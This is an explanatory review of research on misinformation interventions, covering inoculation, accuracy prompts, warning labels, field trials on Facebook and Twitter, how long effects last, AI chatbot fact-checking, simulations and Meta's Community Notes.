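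### Doubt about true information

Other interventions besides inoculation can also make people doubt the truth. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Hoes, Aitken and colleagues tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 2,008 people in the United States, 2,147 in Poland and 1,972 in Hong Kong. Participants either saw realistic social media posts containing one of these measures or were in a control group, and then rated several true and false claims about politics.

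Almost all the interventions lowered belief in the false claims. In the United States and Poland they generally lowered belief in the true claims too. The results in Hong Kong pointed in the same direction but were mostly not statistically significant.

The team also designed a gentler version of each measure. One fact-check focused on the claim instead of blaming the person who made it, one set of tips taught people to spot biased reporting as well as fake news, and one news report explained that misinformation is less common than people fear. These versions had much the same side effect, which suggests that changing the tone won't remove it.

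A fall in belief in true claims doesn't by itself mean that judgement got worse. If belief in false claims fell further, people may have become both more suspicious and better at telling true claims from false ones, as happened with the literacy tips that Guess and colleagues tested. Stafford cites the experiment in the inoculation dispute, but it has little bearing there because none of its six treatments was an inoculation.

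Some interventions avoid the side effect, as Clayton and colleagues found with tags on particular false headlines. Unlike a general warning, which only gives Dana a reason to be suspicious, a tag gives her information about the headline in front of her. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), Guo, Ye and colleagues taught some of their 749 American participants common persuasion strategies and reminded them that a persuasive style doesn't make a claim false. Belief in true claims didn't fall, but the average gain in discernment was not statistically significant, and people improved only on claims about unfamiliar topics.

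Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2023), in *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions*, argue that evaluations should look beyond an intervention's intended effect. At the least, an experiment should include enough true items to show whether people have started to reject them. Readers can check this in the outcome measures column of the toolbox's evidence table. If a row reports only lower belief in false headlines, they can't tell whether the intervention helped people recognize false headlines or made them distrust all headlines.

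### Head-to-head tests

One way to compare interventions fairly is to collect the raw data from past experiments and score it all in the same way. Pfänder and Altay are doing this with d' and c. By June 2025 they had gathered 13 experiments, mostly on labels and literacy tips and none on inoculation. Nearly two-thirds of the 18,654 participants came from one paper by Guess and colleagues. Pfänder and Altay concluded that it was not yet clear whether interventions against misinformation improve discernment or just increase doubt, or which work best.

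A megastudy tests many interventions at once, with the same materials and the same kind of participants, so that their results can be compared. *Combating misinformation* reports one in which 33,233 people in the United States judged true, false and misleading headlines about health and politics. It tested nine prominent interventions, and a wide variety of them improved discernment, both in judging accuracy and in deciding what to share. Its main conclusion is that effective interventions can work through different psychological mechanisms, which gives policymakers some freedom to choose by cost and feasibility.

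The toolbox also has nine entries, but these are broad types of intervention, each with many versions, whereas a megastudy has to test particular versions. Interventions that suit the megastudy's task are also more likely to be included. A six-lesson course in lateral reading, for example, would be hard to fit into an experiment on headlines.

In *Toward a mechanistic understanding of false news sharing*, Gollwitzer, Tump and colleagues (2026) compared fewer interventions and found a clearer ranking. Warning labels and media-literacy tips substantially improved the quality of the news people chose to share. Social-norm messages had a modest effect, and accuracy prompts had only a subtle one. Two of the team's members have worked on the types that did best. Cameron Martel has worked on warning labels, and Ralph Hertwig of the Berlin center has worked on boosts, which include literacy tips.

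The team also used a drift-diffusion model, in which a person starts out leaning towards sharing or not sharing a post, gathers evidence about it, and decides once the evidence passes a threshold. Warning labels changed the initial leaning. Literacy tips acted later, helping people process the content better and making them more cautious before they decided. If the model is right, a label could help users who barely read the post, while tips would help only users who pay it some attention.

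The effects were similar across age groups, political views and levels of social media use, and didn't depend much on how believable a headline was. This last result fits poorly with Pennycook and Rand's finding that accuracy prompts work best on implausible headlines, although the effect Gollwitzer and colleagues found was so small that differences would be hard to detect.

One experiment seems to reverse the order. Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2024), in *Battling the coronavirus 'infodemic' among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria*, recruited 7,498 Kenyans and 7,794 Nigerians through Facebook Messenger and asked which posts about COVID-19 they would share. Warning flags had no effect, while nudges to consider accuracy reduced intentions to share misinformation by 2.3 percentage points, a relative drop of 4.9%. The researchers wanted to discourage false posts without discouraging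 true ones, and their combined measure of success weighted sharing a false post twice as heavily as sharing a true one.

The two studies' results on accuracy prompts are closer than their wording suggests. A drop of 2.3 points is close to the 3.2 points in Pennycook and Rand's pooled experiments, and both effects can fairly be called "subtle". A sample of 15,000 people can detect an effect that small, but a smaller study may miss it. In *Developing an accuracy-prompt toolkit to reduce COVID-19 misinformation online*, some versions of the prompt had about twice the effect of others, so a comparison that uses a weak version will underestimate accuracy prompts as a whole.

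The findings on warning labels do conflict, and several differences could explain why. The wording of the label mattered in Clayton and colleagues' experiment. The organisation behind the label may matter too, though *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes mixed evidence. In one experiment it cites, labels from fact-checkers deterred sharing more than labels from news media, the public or AI. In another, labels from fact-checkers, the public and algorithms worked equally well for politically liberal readers. A flag from an organisation that Kenyan and Nigerian users didn't know or trust might have meant little to them. The toolbox paper also describes interventions as sensitive to cultural differences. Neither of the conflicting experiments can show which explanation is correct.

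The mix of true and false headlines could also change how the interventions rank. Many experiments show people far more falsehoods than they would see online, which might exaggerate the value of any reminder to be careful. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* provides some evidence that nudges still work when false items are rare.

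Labels have another advantage in experiments, because a researcher can label every false headline. Suppose a label cuts sharing of a false post by 30%, but fact-checkers reach only one false post in ten. Sharing of false posts would then fall by about 3% overall. An accuracy prompt that cut sharing of false posts by 8% among everyone who saw it would do more, even though the label would have a larger effect on the posts that carried it.

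## Do the effects last at scale, and is changing individuals enough?

Accuracy prompts can reach everyone in a feed, but most of the evidence for them comes from people who knew they were in an experiment and only had to say what they would share. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin et al., 2024) reports two trials that measured actual sharing, one on Facebook and one on Twitter.

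### Trials on real platforms

A research team at Meta ran the Facebook trial in January and February 2023 with 33 million American users. In the treatment group, accuracy prompts replaced an average of 3.2 ordinary advertisements over three weeks. For example, some users saw tips for thinking critically before sharing, and others saw a nine-second video. The team counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of users or Facebook's own classifier flagged it.

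In the hour after the first prompt, the proportion of users who shared any misinformation was 1.8% lower than in the control group. The effect came from the 6.5% of users who had shared misinformation in the week before the trial. Their chance of sharing it in that hour fell by a relative 2.6%, so if 50 out of 1,000 such users would have shared misinformation without the prompt, about 49 still would after seeing it. Over the full three weeks, the team detected no effect, even among these users.

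An academic team ran the Twitter trial in 2021 and 2022 on 75,763 active users who had recently shared links to low-quality sites, posts about a "deep state" or hashtags from an anti-vaccination protest in Canada. The team targeted the treatment group with about three prompts a day for at least eight days, rotating 50 videos so that people wouldn't learn to ignore them. The treatment group shared 3.7% less low-quality content. Only about 60% of the group ever received a prompt, and the researchers estimate a drop of 6.3% among those who did. The effect didn't weaken during the campaign, which suggests that prompts can keep working if people see them often.

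The same team ran a fourth Twitter experiment with 81,290 less active users, who hadn't shared such content recently, and found no effect, which makes sense because a prompt can't stop people from sharing something they would never have shared. But when the researchers pooled all four experiments, the effect was no longer significant. They also found no significant change in the fraction of people's tweets that were low quality. Pennycook and his co-author David Rand developed accuracy prompts, so they had reason to hope for larger effects.

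The best-known field trial of inoculation measured whether people could recognise manipulation techniques, which is easier to change than what they share. In 2022, a team led by Jon Roozenbeek published the results of running two inoculation videos as advertisements on YouTube. One was about emotional language and the other about false dichotomies, which present two options as if there were no others. About 970,000 people watched for at least 30 seconds, at roughly five cents each. Within a day, YouTube showed some of them one question about which manipulation technique a made-up post used. The 11,432 viewers who answered recognised the technique about 5% more often than 11,200 people who hadn't seen a video. This was just below the smallest effect the team had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

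Every post in the test used a manipulation technique, and one possible answer was "none of these". Viewers who had merely become more suspicious would have scored better by avoiding that answer. YouTube doesn't publish data on what individual users watch, so the team couldn't check whether the videos changed anyone's behaviour.

Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, tested whether the emotional-language video changed behaviour on Twitter/X. They aimed advertisements at 967,640 accounts that followed people whose tweets other users had flagged as misinformation. The advertisements showed either the inoculation video or an unrelated video about children's learning. The inoculation video produced no meaningful change in the emotions people expressed in their posts or in the reliability of the news sites they linked to.

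This is weak evidence that the video doesn't work, because few people saw it. To protect users' privacy, Twitter/X aimed the advertisements at only about 30% of the accounts on the list, and about a quarter of those users watched. So at most 7.5% of the people in the analysis saw a video, and the researchers couldn't tell which ones. If the inoculation video made its viewers share 5% fewer unreliable links, the average drop across the whole group would be 5% of 7.5%, or less than 0.4%.

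Chance differences between the groups could easily hide an effect that small. In the pilot study, 0.475% of the treatment group's tweets with links led to unreliable sites, compared with 0.471% in the control group, a relative difference of about 0.9% in the wrong direction. Roozenbeek and several of his co-authors helped develop the video, so they may prefer to blame the delivery, but the arithmetic supports that explanation.

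Roozenbeek and colleagues also used their data to show how easily a field study can mislead. They compared the two groups' retweets over several periods, ranging from one hour before and after the start of the campaign to the whole study. They found significant effects over some periods, opposite effects over others, and almost none in the one-hour comparison. Anyone who picked a period after seeing the results could have reported either success or failure. They therefore advise researchers to decide beforehand how long they expect an effect to last, and to keep to that plan.

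Their warning applies to the Facebook trial, where the positive result depends on a one-hour period. Lin and Pennycook chose an hour because it roughly covers the browsing session in which a prompt appears. But the three-week result matters more for anyone deciding whether to pay for a similar campaign.

Even a lesson that people learn well may barely affect what they share. Roozenbeek and colleagues point out that few users share misinformation, and that many of those who do are acting from habit or political loyalty. For the lesson to change what the others share, they must pay attention to it and then, before its effect fades, see a false post that they would otherwise have shared. One intervention, a quiz on spotting trolls, did change behaviour for a week. But people who took it retweeted less of everything, which may again mean that they had become warier in general.

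Sharing is also an incomplete measure of success, since people share only a tiny part of what they read. If a video helped Dana, who read the vaccine post, ignore her cousin's claim, counting retweets would not show that.

### How long the effects last

Researchers know little about why some effects last and others don't, as The Communication Initiative notes, and the few estimates vary widely. Roozenbeek and colleagues estimate that the effect of a single accuracy prompt lasts between a few seconds and an hour, and that the effects of games and quizzes last days or weeks.

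Corrections also vary in how long their effects last. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom still improved people's beliefs more than two weeks later. In other research, fact-checks about COVID-19 in the United States, Great Britain and Canada lost their effect within weeks. A more intensive intervention, an hour-long in-person media-literacy class in India, produced no measurable improvement.

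The most detailed evidence on duration concerns inoculation. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 participants. Inoculation by text or video could remain effective for a month, while the effect of games faded sooner. Other research on the emotional-language video found that its effect had decayed within 48 hours, so a month is probably optimistic.

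Some participants received a booster after ten days. According to Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*, people in the text experiment reread the original text and people in the game experiment played a shorter version. In the video experiment, the booster was the full video, a video that reviewed the manipulation techniques, or one that only repeated the warning about being misled. The effect faded over time, but boosters that refreshed people's memory strengthened it. Maertens and colleagues conclude that resistance depends on remembering the lesson as well as on wanting to resist. A school can easily repeat a lesson after ten days, but an advertiser on a platform like Twitter/X may not know who saw the first ad.

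Unlike a video, a conversation can respond to a person's own reasons. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested over a month whether talking with an AI chatbot taught 67 people to spot fake news. Participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that searched the web and argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% on average while they were using it, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without help was 15.3% lower than at the start.

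The study was small, and participants judged only a handful of new items in each session. Because everyone used the chatbot, the study can't show how they would have done over the same month without it.

In the experiment by Jaidka and colleagues, about 2,200 participants in the United States, India and Singapore saw genuine photographs with false captions. Some then got links to fact-checks, some read an explanation, some talked to a chatbot that led them through the steps of checking a claim, and the rest served as a control group. The chatbot gave the largest immediate gain in discernment, but it was small, at about a tenth of a standard deviation. All three kinds of help made people less willing to share false claims.

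A week later, none of the advantages remained. The chatbot group had lost ground compared with the control group, in India even on claims the chatbot had never discussed. Both studies suggest that people come to trust the chatbot's verdict without learning to judge claims themselves. In the toolbox's terms, these chatbots work well enough as refutation but don't work as boosts.

### Cheaper and stronger versions

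AI looks more promising for quickly writing inoculation messages against specific rumours. *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026) describes an experiment that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and the California Institute of Technology ran with 4,293 registered American voters before the 2024 election. The researchers assigned each participant one of five rumours, such as claims about hacked voting systems. Some participants first read a short AI-written article that refuted the rumour, while others read about remote work. Everyone then read a persuasive article promoting the rumour, adapted from the right-wing news site Breitbart.

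Confidence in the rumour rose by an average of 0.43 points on a 10-point scale among people who hadn't read the refutation, and fell slightly among those who had. The benefit was smaller but still present a week later. Once experts had refined the instructions for the AI, its articles worked no worse than versions that received additional human review, which removes much of the work of writing them. But participants in this survey were given the article to read, whereas an election office would have to get voters to open it before the rumour reached them.

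Combining measures is another way to get a larger effect. In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) built a model of how false stories spread, based on models of infectious disease. They fitted it to 10.5 million Twitter posts from 454 bursts of misinformation around the 2020 American election, then simulated how different measures would have changed the total number of posts.

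| Simulated measure | Reduction in posts |
|---|---|
| A nudge that cuts sharing by 10% | 26.4% |
| Slowing the spread of every false story by 10% after four hours | 45.3% |
| Removing all posts about every false story after four hours | 55.6% |
| A modest combination | 53.3% |
| A stronger combination | 63.0% |

A nudge can reduce total sharing by a larger percentage than it reduces each person's sharing, because each share it prevents also prevents the shares that would have followed. In a simplified model where each post leads to 0.8 further posts on average, one original post produces 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 5 posts in total. If a nudge cuts sharing by 10%, each post leads to 0.72 further posts and the total falls by 29%, to about 3.6.

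The modest combination included the 10% nudge, slowed the spread of 5% of the content, removed a fifth of that 5% (1% of the total), and banned some accounts that repeatedly spread false stories. It did about as well as removing everything after four hours, which no platform could realistically do.

However, the model assumes that the nudge works on everyone who discusses a false story, for as long as the story spreads. The trials on Facebook and Twitter found smaller effects, and only among recent sharers. A 2.6% cut in sharing would reduce the total in the simplified chain by about 9%. The 53.3% figure is best read as an estimate of what a combination could achieve if its nudge worked as well in daily life as in surveys.

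Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) provide a partial check with a newer simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*. They criticise the earlier model for leaving out both the network of users and the platform's recommendations. Their model simulates which posts each user sees, then whether the user retweets them. They fitted it to Italian political and news accounts on Twitter from 2018 to 2022, and used it to test inoculation, accuracy prompts and a chronological feed without algorithmic ranking.

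Inoculation lowered average retweets by 1.6 per user each month, and accuracy prompts lowered them by 0.3. Neither made much difference to how far audiences were divided into separate groups. A chronological feed reduced this separation in every simulation and spread people's attention over more accounts, but it also lowered retweets by 1.5 per user.

Pisani and colleagues didn't measure the amount of misinformation, so their results neither confirm nor refute the 53.3% figure. The comparison favours the feed, because it affected every account in the simulation, while the other two measures affected only unreliable ones. But they generously assumed that inoculation lasts a full month. Teaching people to resist falsehoods was never designed to change the structure of public debate, and their work mainly shows that it is unlikely to do so.

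### The case for changing the system

In 2022, the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein criticised their own field for concentrating on individuals. They use "i-frame" for approaches that treat a social problem as a matter of individual choices, and "s-frame" for approaches that focus on the rules and incentives people live under. *Countering Misinformation* cites them for the same distinction between individual-level and system-level interventions.

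Chater and Loewenstein argue that i-frame measures usually have small effects and draw attention away from reforms that would do more. Companies that would lose from such reforms therefore have a reason to promote individual solutions. Chater and Loewenstein's examples include the oil company BP, which popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint. A social media company could similarly pay for media-literacy lessons while its ranking algorithm continues to reward sensational posts.

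The field trials support the first part of the argument, at least for sharing. The second part, about diversion, is harder to establish. Industry ties are common in research on misinformation sharing, which is consistent with diversion but doesn't prove it. Proof would require evidence that governments or voters lose interest in regulation when platforms adopt individual-level measures.

*Rethinking Misinformation Interventions* defends individual-level measures by attributing the disappointment with them partly to inflated expectations and the search for a single "magic bullet". This implies that small effects are worth having as part of a larger set of measures. Lin and Pennycook add that nobody can moderate messages in encrypted apps such as WhatsApp, where a habit of checking sources still works.

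The toolbox's authors accept much of the criticism. They write, as quoted by The Communication Initiative, that "system-level interventions may be particularly effective and long-lasting." The Max Planck Institute for Human Development calls algorithm reform, stronger content moderation and measures that make misinformation less profitable "also essential". The "may" is warranted because field evidence for system-level measures is also mixed. Pisani and colleagues cite an experiment in which Facebook and Instagram users who switched to a chronological feed put less effort into engaging with posts but became no less polarised.

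Freedom of expression is the strongest reason to prefer individual-level measures. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that removing posts and banning accounts will work if a platform does enough of it, but that this restricts free speech and lets private companies decide what is true. Teaching Dana lateral reading, unlike removing posts, leaves Dana's cousin free to share the infertility claim.

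The free-speech argument applies to content moderation, which is only one kind of system-level measure. A chronological feed doesn't silence anyone, and neither does public funding for broadcasters, which the toolbox paper also mentions. Roozenbeek and colleagues refer to proposals to make networks of fake accounts more expensive to run. Some individual-level measures have the same problem as content moderation, since a warning label also requires someone to decide what is true. A government worried about censorship therefore has reason to choose carefully among system-level measures, but not to avoid them all.

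### What platforms have done since 2025

Meta, the largest social media company, ended its professional fact-checking in the United States in January 2025, as Yaktu's *Meta teste les notes d'utilisateurs dans 16 pays d'Amérique latine* (2026) reports. It replaced the programme with Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. A user's note appears under a post only if enough contributors with differing views find it helpful.

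In September 2026, Meta began testing the system in 16 Latin American countries, where it may also replace fact-checkers. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, responded with a public statement asking Meta to keep both fact-checkers and notes. The Board warned that notes are not a sufficient replacement and that relying on them could cause real-world harm, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

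Meta presents its US figures for Community Notes as a success. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) quotes Meta as saying that after a year and a half, more than 1.4 million contributors had produced more than 50,000 notes, and that over 200 million people in the United States saw one in July. That is roughly one published note for every 28 contributors, or about 90 notes a day across three platforms. Mündges worries that contributors who never see their notes published will stop writing them.

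Community Notes seem to appear on few false posts. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found notes on 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. The sample includes only posts that site chose to check, and users may have added notes to other false posts it missed. Still, at 3% coverage, notes that cut sharing of the posts they appeared on by 30% would reduce total sharing of false posts by less than 1%.

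Researchers also find it harder to check such effects independently. Pisani and colleagues note that platforms have restricted the interfaces that scientists relied on to collect data. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give researchers access, but enforcement has been slow. Lin and Pennycook's academic team collected its Twitter data through the company's official interface in 2021 and 2022, and the Facebook trial needed Meta's staff.
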